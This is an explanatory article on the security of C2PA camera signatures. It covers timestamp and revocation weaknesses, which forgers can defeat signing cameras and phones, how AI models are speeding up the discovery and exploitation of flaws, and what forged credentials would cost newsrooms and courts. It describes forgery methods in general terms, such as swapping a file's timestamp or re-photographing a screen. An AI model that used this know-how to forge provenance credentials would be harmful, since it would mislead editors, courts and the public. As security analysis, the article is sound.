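Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to make the check compulsory and to permit revocation lists, which version 2.3 rules out. With a list, the validator downloads the numbers of all the certificates an authority has revoked and searches them on its own machine, so the authority doesn't learn which certificate is being checked. Apple's system uses a list on the recipient's device for the same reason. C2PA objects that lists can be large and slow to download, which is true of only some designs, as the arithmetic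 below shows.

### What Golaszewski and colleagues tested

The study covers version 2.2 of the specifications, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance program. In their summary, the researchers extend their criticism of the specifications to versions 2.3 and 2.4. The researchers, most of whom work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, call the study the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. It includes the first formal analysis of C2PA's protocols.

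Formal analysis means describing a protocol mathematically and using software to find the essentially different ways it can run when an attacker can intercept, alter and replay messages. If the camera and the validator end up with different values for the same data in any of those runs, the protocol has a gap. Golaszewski and colleagues reported in the abstract of a February 2026 talk that the two sides reliably agree on the assertions but not on the timestamp.

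A timestamp authority's stamp depends on the camera's signature, but nothing in the signed material depends on the stamp. Anyone who has the file can therefore remove the stamp, request a new one for the same signature and attach that instead. The researchers did this to an image, and C2PA validators showed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original.

An honest timestamp authority won't issue a stamp with an old date, so swapping the timestamp can only make a photograph look newer. It can't make a forgery appear to predate the revocation. However, someone could give a copy of a genuine photograph a stamp from after the revocation, which would make it look like one of the forgeries. The original file would still pass. The researchers propose including timestamp evidence in the signed assertions, so that nobody could swap it.

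The researchers also found that two validators could disagree about whether the same image was valid, or whether AI had made it. They blame manifests that don't state which version of the standard they follow, and rules that let validators ignore malformed fields. Validators also can't detect changes to parts of the file that the hash leaves out, such as the location in the researchers' Pixel 10 Pro example.

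In February 2026 they wrote that C2PA "achieves its limited goal" of making the assertions tamper-evident, though they thought this goal insufficient. By April they had concluded that C2PA achieves none of its goals. Revocation seems to explain much of the change, because they argue in the April summary that a validator that accepts a compromised key defeats every other guarantee. They are right about compromised keys, but their later verdict is less sweeping in practice than it sounds, because a change to the flood photograph's signed assertions will still show up if nobody has compromised the camera that took it.

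### What has changed since

The researchers don't list which of their suggestions version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted, but some changes in version 2.3 closely match their complaints. A manifest can now include the version of the specification its maker followed. A validator, the software that checks a manifest, can record the version and trust list it used, which should make it easier to find out why two validators disagree. C2PA also clarified how validators should handle the authority's answers about revocation.

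According to the February abstract, Google's first Pixel software left important metadata out of the signed claims, so this may be what Google improved. Any such improvement must have been incomplete, because the researchers could still change the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph in their April example.

Version 2.3 did not adopt the most important suggestion for repairing a break, and the online check remains optional. According to the researchers, version 2.4 did not address the suggestion either.

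C2PA does not appear to have replied to the study directly. The white paper that C2PA's technical working group wrote in September 2025 answers similar criticisms from before the study. It points out that the same kind of certificate has protected websites and PDF documents for decades, and that signers can store both a timestamp and the authority's answer about revocation. It also acknowledges that C2PA had never requested an independent review of its specifications, though it lists two public ones, from the American standards agency NIST and from the National Security Agency and its foreign partners. (One of Golaszewski's co-authors works for the NSA.)

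This is a reasonable defence of the standard's design. The white paper describes what careful implementers can do, and a company that followed all of C2PA's recommendations would avoid several of the problems. But the researchers tested existing products, and the recipient of a photograph has no influence over whether the camera's maker followed those recommendations.

### Separating honest photographs from forgeries

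Suppose that the photojournalist took the flood picture in March, that somebody found a way to forge pictures from the same camera model in June, and that the maker revoked the certificates in September. The flood picture ought to survive. Write *t*ₛ for the time on its trusted stamp, *t*ᵦ for the time when forgery became possible, and *t*ᵣ for the time of revocation. A photograph is safe if

*t*ₛ < *t*ᵦ,

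and suspect if its stamp falls between *t*ᵦ and *t*ᵣ. A validator usually knows only *t*ᵣ. If it accepts everything before that date, it also accepts three months of forgeries. The authority could solve this by dating the revocation back to June, at the expense of honest photographs from the summer.

But somebody has to know *t*ᵦ, and the date a researcher publishes a flaw is only the latest it can be. The group that released another PlayStation 3 key had apparently held it for some time. If the flaw has been in the hardware since launch, a cautious court might treat the launch date as *t*ᵦ, and then no signature would have a timestamp early enough to be trusted.

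C2PA's specification supports cut-off dates in two places. A certificate authority's response about a revoked certificate includes the date of revocation, and each entry on the trust list can have a start and an end date. C2PA could therefore stop trusting a whole certificate authority from a given day and still accept photographs signed before then, provided they have a trusted timestamp. The validator has to judge photographs without one by today's date, so they fail however old they are.

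In version 2.3, a validator that queries the authority online about an old photograph may accept the answer only if the photograph's timestamp falls within the period the answer covers. An answer given today normally covers a period that starts about now. Read literally, the rule would make a validator reject a picture stamped last year even if its certificate is still good. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the rule for stored answers also accepts earlier timestamps, but two programmers could implement the online rule differently.

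What the timestamp covers also matters. C2PA's older method stamps the claim, while the newer one, introduced with version 2.1 in 2024, stamps the signature. A stamp on the claim shows that the claim existed on a certain day, but somebody might have signed it later. In a review of a draft internet standard for timestamps, Santesson warned that software confusing the two kinds of stamp could accept signatures made after the key had been revoked.

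The Pixel 10 issues its own timestamps from a protected clock. Nobody has reported tampering with that clock, but a forger who gained control of it could date new pictures to before the break, which would make the comparison between *t*ₛ and *t*ᵦ useless. An independent timestamp authority can fail too, and C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether the authority's certificate has been revoked.

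### One camera, a whole model or a single photograph

Even with good timestamps, the maker must decide how much to revoke. In a hypothetical example, a model has 200,000 cameras, each with its own certificate and 2,000 signed photographs, or 400 million photographs in all. Twenty owners have each made 50 forgeries, and investigators have identified five of the twenty cameras.

| What the maker revokes | Forgeries removed | Genuine photographs lost |
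|---|---|---|
| The five identified cameras | 250 of 1,000 | 9,750 |
| The whole model | All 1,000 | About 400 million |
| The whole model, for the last quarter of the period only | All 1,000, if forgery began then | About 100 million |

Revoking the five cameras does little harm, and most of the photographs it discredits belong to forgers anyway. To remove the other 750 forgeries, the maker would have to discredit more than half a million genuine photographs for each forgery. That count exaggerates the damage, because hardly anyone will ever check the signatures on most of these photographs. The serious harm would be to the few owners who need their signatures, such as a photographer whose picture is evidence in a trial.

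The decision also depends on the flaw. If a thief has copied one camera's key, the maker can justifiably revoke that camera. But if every camera of the model has the same flaw, the five known cases are only the ones investigators happened to find, and other cameras of that model could be compromised too.

On the Pixel 10, each photograph has its own certificate, so revoking one discredits only that picture and harms nobody else. But a forger's 50 pictures have 50 unrelated certificates, and investigators have to find each one separately. The lack of a link between certificates stops a government from tracing an anonymous photographer's other pictures, but it also makes the forger's other pictures harder for a fact-checker to find.

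Apple's solution is a private record of which sensor took which photograph, but the drawback is that Apple holds the record. A phone could instead use one certificate for each day's photographs. A single proven forgery would then discredit everything the phone signed that day, and outsiders could link photographs taken on the same day but not on different days. I know of no camera maker that does this.

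Whether revocation lists are practical also depends on the number of certificates. If an entry takes 40 bytes, a list of all 200,000 cameras in the example would be 8 megabytes, about the size of one photograph. If 5 million phones each took 3,000 photographs, with a separate certificate for each photograph, the list of 15 billion certificates would be 600 gigabytes. C2PA's objection to lists is therefore weak for cameras like Nikon's but strong for phones like Google's, at least if the whole model needs revoking. In that case, Google would have to revoke the certificate of the authority that issued the phones' certificates, and rely on timestamps to keep earlier photographs valid.

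Google can also stop giving certificates to phones that lack a security update, much as Intel moves its processors to new attestation keys. This limits future forgeries without discrediting genuine photographs, but existing forgeries remain valid.

### Photographs that outlive their certificates

A photograph can lose its valid status without any break. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They contrast this with American record-keeping rules, which require records to be kept for 22 months for elections, two years for political advertisements and 25 months for certain financial records.

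C2PA's white paper addresses this with a method modelled on the European Union's levels for electronic signatures. A timestamp shows that the signature existed before the certificate expired. A stored response from the certificate authority shows that the certificate had not been revoked at the time. With both, and with new timestamps added over the years, a signature can reach the EU's level for long-term archiving. An archive should add the first timestamp as soon as the photograph arrives, in case the certificate is about to expire.

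The validator must also trust whoever issued the timestamp. In slides for a conference on photo metadata, Bray (2025) noted that the timestamp on a Pixel 10 photograph showed as "untrusted". Validators that follow C2PA's rules ignore such a timestamp, so the photograph would fail validation once its certificate expired, even though Google built a clock into the phone. This may have been an early problem that an updated trust list could fix.

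Over several decades, someone could also build a quantum computer large enough to work out a camera's private key from its public key, then sign a new picture as if it came from a camera made in 2026. All the signature methods that C2PA version 2.3 allows are vulnerable to this attack. Security agencies advise organisations to start replacing these methods before such a computer exists, and Apple's reference images already include a signature designed to resist one.

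An archive can protect existing photographs without having the camera sign them again, by adding a quantum-resistant timestamp to each whole file while the old methods are still secure. The new stamp would show that the photograph, its signature and its first timestamp all existed before anyone could have forged them. But version 2.3 applies its list of permitted methods to timestamps too, so a C2PA validator would ignore the new stamp. Until C2PA extends the list, an archive would have to store that stamp separately and check it with other software.

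## Which forgers can these schemes withstand?

Revocation undoes only the forgeries that somebody has noticed. Until then, how far to trust a signature depends on who could have faked it. An intelligence agency may be able to forge a signature that a prankster with an image editor could not.

Here, a design withstands a forger if the forger can't make a properly working validator accept a false picture as an unaltered photograph from the device. Three designs cover most of the field. Canon's and Nikon's pre-C2PA signing cameras kept the key in ordinary camera hardware, and nothing outside the camera checked its software. An attested phone such as the Pixel 10 keeps its key in a security chip and must prove its condition before it receives a certificate. A signing sensor, as in Apple's iPhone 18 Pro, signs the raw readings before the rest of the phone receives them.

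| Forger | Key in ordinary camera hardware | Attested phone | Signing sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone editing a file | Holds | Holds | Holds (inferred) |
| Hobbyist with a camera and a screen | Fails | Fails (inferred) | Probably fails (inferred) |
| Skilled person using public exploits | Fails once a method is public | Fails while a public flaw stays open | Probably holds (inferred) |
| Funded laboratory or forensic firm | Fails | Probably fails (inferred) | Unknown |
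| State | Fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) | Probably fails (inferred) |
| Insider at a maker or certificate authority | Fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |

The inferred judgements come from a device's design or from what happened to other devices, because there is no published test to settle them.

### Editing a file, or photographing a screen

All three designs stop a forger who can only edit files, because changing a pixel breaks the signature and an image editor cannot make a valid new one.

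The exceptions involve the photograph's metadata. Golaszewski and colleagues used only software to change the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph and give another image a later timestamp, and validators flagged neither change. Apple's sensor signs its own metadata and the earlier time limit together with the pixels, so such changes should fail there, though this is inferred from the design, not from a test.

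A forger at this level can also try to fool the reader. C2PA lists home-made certificates that imitate a real signer's, and text spelled with look-alike letters. A validator that applies the trust list correctly won't report a home-made certificate as trusted, so that trick works only if the software is faulty. Look-alike letters can fool a hurried reader even when the software works correctly.

A forger's simplest choice is to publish the fake without a signature, which is enough for many purposes. Young and colleagues mention an internal Microsoft analysis of 14 kinds of harm, including blackmail, harassment and phishing. The analysts expected signed manifests, watermarks or fingerprints to help little against some of them. Blackmail, for instance, can work without anyone running a validator on the fake.

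A hobbyist with a camera and a screen is the first forger who can get a valid signature on a false picture. Vilesov and colleagues did this by photographing an AI-generated image with a C2PA app. Horshack got a Nikon Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture without using a screen. Sony's depth check may catch some photographs of screens, but nobody has published figures on how well it works.

Developers raised the same objection to Apple's design soon after it appeared, according to InfoQ. Apple doesn't say whether its fraud checks look for screens. Gregory notes that apps for trustworthy photography have included such checks for a while, so Apple may well have one. That possibility is the only reason for the "probably" in the table's "probably fails" entry for the sensor.

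### Public exploits, laboratories and states

Attested phones do badly against a skilled person whenever somebody has released a working exploit (software that takes advantage of a flaw). Forging a Pixel credential originally took hardware skills, but Buchanan writes that "*anyone*" could do it once such software was public. He demonstrated this on older Pixels, so applying the judgement to the Pixel 10 is also an inference.

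The Pixel is also close to the best case for phones using C2PA. Google says, in a passage Buchanan quotes, that only Android currently lets a phone app reach C2PA's higher assurance level.

Apple claims that neither a software jailbreak, which removes the phone's restrictions, nor tampering with the sensor can undermine a reference image. This is easier to believe for jailbreaks, because the operating system handles only pixels the sensor has already signed. Tampering is a physical attack, which is the kind that laboratories specialise in.

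ElcomSoft broke both Canon's and Nikon's earlier systems. Buchanan says phone forensics firms stockpile unreported flaws, so such a firm could probably break the security of even a fully patched attested phone.

No comparable evidence exists about the signing sensor. Roche needed about two years, on and off, to extract a key from a token whose chip had passed demanding laboratory tests, so a patient specialist can still break good hardware. But a laboratory that copied the key from one of Apple's sensors would also need the matching Secure Enclave's signature, and would have to get its pictures past Apple's fraud scoring. If Apple noticed, it could revoke everything from that sensor. A laboratory might therefore manage a handful of expensive forgeries, or none, and either guess is defensible.

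Young and colleagues expect states to be able to undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints "even when the algorithms/implementations used are state of the art". This is an expectation, not a finding, and they wrote it eight months before Apple announced its sensor. It is still the sensible assumption for anyone planning to rely on signatures in a war. A state can also stage an event and photograph it with an unmodified camera, and any of the three designs will sign the result.

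### Insiders

An insider belongs at the bottom of the table because of their access, even though they may have no money and little technical skill. Young and colleagues trust data centres chiefly because the administrators want the service to work properly, which isn't true of an insider who forges pictures.

The harm one insider could do depends on the design. If a factory loads private keys into cameras, somebody there could keep copies. The Pixel 10 and Apple's sensor generate their own keys, which removes that opportunity. But somebody with enough control over Google's certificate authority might still certify a key that doesn't belong to any phone. With Apple, the equivalent risk is that somebody misuses the service that signs every finished reference image.

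Apple says outside experts can examine the software that develops each picture. A separate service adds the final signature after that software approves the picture, so the controls on that service matter just as much. Because all reference images carry the same Apple signature, a recipient would have little chance of spotting a fake that an insider had gotten signed.

An outsider can sometimes gain an insider's powers by deceit. For example, C2PA's threat analysis includes an attacker who tricks a certificate authority into signing with another customer's credentials.

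Outsiders made all the published forgeries on Canon, Nikon and Google devices. That is only mildly reassuring, because they were researchers and hobbyists who wanted the public to know, while an insider would want to keep a forgery secret.

### What moves a forger up or down the table

The ranking assumes that each forger does their own work with their own money, which often isn't so. A forger who earns *V* from each accepted fake makes a profit if *V* is greater than the average cost, *F*/*n* + *c*. Rearranged, the method pays for itself once

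*n* > *F*/(*V* − *c*).

Suppose, to use invented figures, that each false insurance claim brings in €500 and each picture costs €10 to make. A camera and a good screen costing €2,000 pay for themselves with the fifth claim, and a laboratory method costing €40,000 does so with the 82nd. One driver with a dented car can't justify the laboratory method, but a criminal ring can, even if it has no laboratory of its own. For a state that wants a false picture of a border attack, *V* is so large that *n* = 1 may be enough.

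If *m* forgers share a method, the cost to each falls to

*F*/(*mn*) + *c*

for every picture. Sold to 1,000 people, the €40,000 method costs each of them €40 before they have made a single forgery. Someone who can barely edit a file then has a specialist's abilities.

Whether a method can spread like this depends on what the devices have in common. Canon's older cameras shared one key per model, so extracting it from one camera was enough to forge signatures for every camera of that model. Forgers can exploit an Android flaw on every phone with the same unpatched software, even though each phone has its own keys. A key copied from a single signing sensor is harder to share, because Apple could trace every forgery to that sensor. But Apple's separate keys would offer much less protection if all its sensors had the same flaw.

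Time matters as well, particularly for attested phones. Suppose that usable exploits become public at random, *λ* times a year on average, and that each works for *w* years before Google refuses certificates to phones without the patch. On any given day, the probability that at least one exploit works is

1 − *e*^(−*λw*).

With two exploits a year and a month to close each one, that comes to about 15%. With six a year it is 39%, and closing each within half a month brings it back down to 22%. (These numbers are invented too.)

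A forger with a deadline, such as an election, needs an exploitable flaw in the camera's security that week, while an insurance fraudster can wait for one. Therefore, even if cameras are exploitable only a small percentage of the time, their signatures give little protection against forgers who don't care about the date on the picture.

### Flaws found by AI

AI has probably been raising *λ*. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at hacking. Since then, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), AI has been finding flaws faster than companies or governments can fix them. The number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. That count covers all kinds of software, and people found some of the flaws without AI.

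Individual companies have seen larger jumps. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually finds 5 to 10 flaws a month, but it found 75 using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

A forger must find a flaw and then make it work in practice, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, warns against confusing the two abilities.

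For signing phones, the ability to exploit flaws is the bigger worry. Taking over a modern phone often requires combining several flaws, and Palo Alto's researchers found the models increasingly able to link seemingly minor flaws into a working attack. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, saw Mythos Preview find and exploit flaws on its own in controlled tests, work that would take professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. The table's third row lists a skilled person, but someone with much less skill may soon be able to do the same.

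Real attacks have increased too. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations had almost doubled.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the security company VulnCheck. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher who said in July that AI was for now helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. The 1% figure is a good reason not to equate 100,000 disclosed flaws with 100,000 working attacks. It is less reassuring about forgery, because investigators learn of most attacks from traces left on victims' machines, whereas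 a forger attacks their own phone and has no reason to report it.

Patches can also help attackers, since comparing the old software with the new shows what the maker changed. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI system that automates this. A forger will leave the phone unpatched on purpose, so the exploit remains useful until Google stops certifying phones that lack the update. Waiting gives forgers more time, but stopping too soon also cuts off honest photographers whose phones haven't yet received the patch.

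None of this has to favour forgers in the long run. Google can use the same models to find and fix flaws in its own software before anyone else finds them. The wave of AI-prompted patches may also be easing. Hendrix and Faler cite a report from November that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux system on which Android is built, thinks it has peaked.

The most likely effect is a wider gap between devices that receive frequent updates and devices that don't. A phone could come out of this period with fewer flaws than it had before. A camera last updated in 2024 still has every flaw it had then, and anyone looking for them now has far better tools. The effect on signing sensors is harder to predict, because the figures for 2026 are mostly about software and the sensors' main protections are in hardware.

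### What a valid signature is worth

The ranking matters to an editor because it determines how many of the fakes that reach a news desk could carry a valid signature. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an editor starts with even odds that a photograph is genuine, and that 80% of genuine photographs and 0.1% of fakes carry a valid signature. A valid signature is then 0.8/0.001 = 800 times as likely on a genuine photograph as on a fake, so finding one raises the odds that the photograph is genuine to 800 to 1.

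Now let a share *q* of the fakes come from forgers who can sign 80% of theirs, while the rest stay at 0.1%. The share of all fakes with a valid signature becomes

*f* = 0.8*q* + 0.001(1 − *q*),

and the signature multiplies the odds by 0.8/*f*.

| Share of fakes from equipped forgers, *q* | Odds that a signed photograph is genuine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 89 to 1 | 98.9% |
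| 5% | About 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 20% | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| All | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the last row, forgers sign their pictures exactly as often as honest photographers do, and the signature says nothing.

The ratio falls fastest as *q* first rises above zero. If one fake in a hundred comes from an equipped forger, the ratio has already fallen by almost nine-tenths. Beyond that point it is roughly 1/*q*, and the other forgers hardly affect it. At *q* = 5%, a camera maker who cut the other forgers' success rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, would raise the ratio only from 19.5 to just under 20.

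So the editor should ask which rows of the table include people who would want to fake this particular picture. For a picture of a burst water main, perhaps only the first two rows do, and the signature is then strong evidence if the camera can distinguish a real scene from an image on a screen. For a picture of troops crossing a border, those people include states, and *q* could be high whichever of the three designs the camera uses.

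The result also depends on the starting odds. If the editor thinks a picture from an unknown account has a one in ten chance of being genuine, a ratio of 19.5 raises that probability to only 68%.

### When there is no signature

A missing signature can also be evidence. In the example without equipped forgers, 20% of genuine photographs and 99.9% of fakes have no signature. A missing signature therefore multiplies the odds that a photograph is genuine by 0.2/0.999, or about 0.2, so an editor who began with even odds should now put the chance at 17%.

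That inference works only if most genuine photographs are signed, and very few are. IPTC's Metawatch project, which collects pictures from websites, found C2PA data in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) between May and July 2026. If 0.22% of genuine photographs carried signatures and no fakes did, a missing signature would lower the probability that a picture is genuine only from 50% to about 49.9%.

Even the figure of 15 is too generous, because none had a camera maker's signature. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. One of Adobe's three may have started as a signed camera photograph that somebody then edited in Adobe's software. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website.

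Finding none in 6,845 images still gives a rough upper limit on the share with a camera maker's signature. If that share were *p*, the probability of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^6,845, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.044%. The share on such websites is therefore probably below one in 2,300. The limit is rough because images from the same website tend to be alike in whether they keep their credentials.

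Two of the 15 failed validation. One had an expired certificate, and the other's data had changed after signing. IPTC says such changes usually happen when a web service compresses the picture again. A failed validation therefore doesn't prove forgery either.

The numbers will probably rise slowly as more phones and cameras sign photographs. Only two expensive phones can capture Apple's reference images, for example, and the photographer has to switch on a mode to do so. Users in the European Union could not capture them at launch, according to The Next Web's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro has variable aperture*.

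Signatures are also weaker evidence when few genuine photographs carry them. Suppose that 0.22% of genuine photographs have a valid camera signature, which is a generous estimate, and that 0.3% of fakes come from forgers who sign 80% of theirs. Then at least 0.24% of fakes are signed, slightly more than the share of genuine photographs, so a valid signature on a picture of unknown origin would count slightly against it. Nothing suggests that so many forgers can sign fakes yet. A news desk can avoid the problem by working with photographers it knows sign everything, since close to 100% of their genuine pictures carry a signature.

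## What a failure would cost newsrooms, courts and the public

Nobody has publicly documented a forged camera signature that deceived a newsroom or a court. The people who forged pictures on Nikon and Google devices announced it themselves, and their forgeries did little harm. Any estimate of the harm from a serious failure has to rely on related evidence, such as how judges treat recordings that somebody calls fake and how people in experiments react to labels.

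### Newsrooms

News agencies have mostly tested signing as a way to track their own photographers' work. In March and April 2023, Violeta Santos Moura photographed the front line in eastern Ukraine for Reuters with one of six prototype Canon cameras. Simon's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* describes the system. The camera signed each picture with its own key, stored in its firmware, and sent the file to the newsroom's server by Wi-Fi. Starling Lab, a research group working with Reuters, checked the signature against the public keys of known cameras and registered the file on several blockchains, public ledgers that are very hard to alter. It then logged every crop, colour correction and new caption.

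A key stored in firmware is poorly protected compared with one in the Pixel 10's security chip. But a stranger would still have had trouble passing off a forged picture, because its signature had to match a camera already known to Starling. And if somebody extracted the camera's key in 2027, Reuters could still use the blockchain records to show that Moura's files existed in 2023.

Ordinary newsroom software caused more trouble than forgers. The agency's picture management system rewrote part of the metadata whenever someone uploaded a file, which broke the C2PA manifest. It also overwrote old versions without keeping a log, so Starling had to build its own record of the changes.

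The French agency AFP began testing signed capture with Nikon in January 2024. According to Nikon Rumors' *AFP validates a certification test of its photos via the C2PA standard* (2025), AFP announced a successful large-scale test in February 2025. Nikon later offered signing to its customers, then had to revoke their certificates. Reuters tested the two Canon models that now work with Canon's system for news organisations. Canon (2026) reports that Reuters found they generated authenticated data reliably, but doesn't mention any attempt to forge a picture. Canon also warns that the capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong.

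An unsigned fake can already do a lot of damage if it spreads faster than the corrections. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a fabricated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated as breaking news in 2023. A forged picture with a valid signature would be more likely to fool a careful editor, because it could pass the check that the newsroom had added to stop fakes. An agency that accepted it would send it to all its clients under its own name. After the correction, people would have a reason to doubt the agency's other signed pictures too.

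The harm from such a failure would depend on which other checks the newsroom had kept. Nikon said one aim of its work with AFP was to "streamline the fact-checking process". That is sensible for routine pictures, but a newsroom that stops phoning photographers because their cameras sign everything will have no other check if the signatures can't be trusted.

### How people read labels and credentials

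*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) reports the most relevant experiment. In it, 595 participants from the United States and Britain judged social media-style pictures and videos that came with information about their origin and edits. This information often lowered trust and made people doubt deceptive media, particularly when it revealed that somebody had combined several pictures. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest media, confusing the credibility of the record with that of the media itself.

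A genuine photograph can end up with an invalid record just by passing through software like the system at Reuters. A mass revocation would invalidate the records of every photograph from a camera model at once. If people reacted as they did in the experiment, many would conclude that the photographs were false, even though an invalid record only removes one reason to believe them.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) studied labels on AI-generated images. Participants judged news posts largely by whether the image had a label, and the labels didn't make them pay more attention to the claim itself. Labels helped people reject false claims with labelled AI images, but also made them easier to mislead with unlabelled AI images and with real photographs attached to false claims. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), which reviews this research, adds that participants grew more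 sceptical of true claims when a labelled AI image illustrated them.

So labels can raise belief in false content and lower belief in true content, even when every label is correct. About half the participants in the 2025 study, including people who had seen only correct labels, suspected that some of the real images were mislabelled. Most also predicted that users would lose trust if even a few images were mislabelled, though the study did not measure this effect.

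A camera credential marks a picture as a photograph, the opposite of what an AI label does. These experiments therefore apply to it only by analogy, and none appears to have tested a forged photograph with a valid camera credential. If people rely on the label instead of the claim, a label like YouTube's "Captured with a camera" would make a forgery more convincing. It would also make a genuine photograph with a false caption more convincing, even if the camera's security were intact.

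Platforms currently label AI-made content inconsistently. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded AI-made files carrying standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of them. Of the deepfakes that experts identified in the sample, the platforms labelled 33%. People who assume an unlabelled picture is real will often be wrong.

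### What American courts require

A party that offers a photograph in a US federal court must show that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find the photograph authentic, and a witness who knows the scene can usually provide it. Other rules let a party authenticate machine output by showing that the process gives accurate results, or submit a written certification in place of live testimony.

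A camera signature would easily fit these evidence rules, but a judge may treat it as proof of more than it covers. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule on machine processes confuses authenticity with reliability. A signature could cause the same confusion, because it can show which key signed a file without showing that the camera was working properly.

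The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. It has two steps:

1. The party calling an item fake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that somebody fabricated it with generative AI.
2. If that party succeeds, the side offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic.

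The committee decided in May 2026 not to propose this rule yet, because courts had seen few cases. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) had faced a deepfake challenge. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* says the survey also showed that an objection that merely calls evidence a "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms.

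The committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask experts whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta warned that month that deepfakes could cause trouble for the courts. But by November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

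Law professor Daniel Capra collected recent cases in an April 2026 memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which he advises as its reporter. He doesn't mention a camera signature in any of the five cases below.

| Case | Grounds for calling the evidence fake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, California, 2025 | Robotic speech, and lips that didn't match the words | Judge found the videos fake and dismissed the whole case |
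| *Matter of M.S.*, New York, 2026 | Technical skill of a person who had held the videos | Court ruled 4–3 that nobody had properly authenticated them |
| *State v. Amyda*, Iowa, 2026 | None beyond the claim | Video admitted |
| *DeMissie v. Ford*, Nevada, 2026 | A jolt of 2.44 seconds in the footage | Claim rejected after an expert report and the judge's own viewing |
| *Burnley v. Valentin*, Virginia, 2026 | The defendant denied being the speaker | Recording accepted after a witness recognised the voice |

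*Mendones* is the only one of these cases in which the court found that the evidence was fake, and Capra calls its videos among the worst deepfakes ever. In the other cases, the allegation that evidence was fake was enough to cause the work. That work is a documented harm of what lawyers call the liar's dividend, the advantage that known fakes give to people who want to deny genuine evidence.

### Whether a signature would shift the burden

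Neither the current rules nor the draft gives a signature any special status, so the party offering a signed photograph would still have to authenticate it. But the signature could help that party at both steps of Rule 901(c). It would make it harder for the opponent to show that the picture might be fabricated, and if the opponent succeeded, it would help the offering party show that the picture was "more likely than not" authentic.

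A public break would weaken that advantage but might not destroy it. In a note to the draft rule, the committee cites a case in which the court excluded a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in evidence. By the same reasoning, a court might not let a lawyer show the jury one of Buchanan's forgeries without some evidence about the particular phone. That seems fair to honest photographers, but a defendant facing a forgery made by a secret method would have great difficulty finding such evidence and might never get past the first step.

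The draft also covers only fabrication by generative AI. It would not cover a signed photograph of a staged scene or of a conventional photomontage on a screen. The committee has been considering whether to extend the draft to all AI, but that would not cover either case.

Erica Yew, a California judge quoted in Capra's memo, worries about the opposite shift. If fakes become common, a defendant could have to prove that a video is false and that they didn't do what it shows. Signatures could make this worse if jurors assumed that a signed video must be true. They could also hurt the side offering an unsigned picture, although a missing signature shouldn't count as evidence of fabrication while most photographs in court carry no provenance data.

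Courts can't expect jurors and judges to catch a forgery by eye. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, tried to tell authentic from AI-generated material. Each participant judged 28 images, videos, sound clips and passages of text. Their accuracy on images was no better than chance, and they too readily accepted synthetic images as genuine. Legal training made no difference, and participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The researchers recommend that courts routinely look into a file's provenance but never rely on a single tool to determine whether it is authentic.

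Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner also quoted by Capra, prefers to examine the device that took the picture. A real photograph sits on a phone among thousands of others, with matching records of when and how each file appeared, and a forger has to fake all of that too. Examining the device would give a court some protection against a broken signature scheme, but it costs money. The judge in *Mendones* suspected other exhibits too but had neither the funding nor the expertise to test them.

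### Witnesses without a reliable signature

The dismissal of real footage from Syria is a documented harm, and it prompted Gregory and his colleagues to build their own tools. Any estimate of how much a broken signature scheme would add to that harm is a prediction.

If a phone's signatures became a normal way to verify evidence of abuses and somebody then showed how to forge them, a government accused of an attack could point to a published forgery and dismiss every video from that phone model. That technical argument would sound much better than a plain denial. The 2023 experiment suggests that some of the audience wouldn't understand that a broken signature proves nothing either way, so the witness could end up worse off than someone with an unsigned video.

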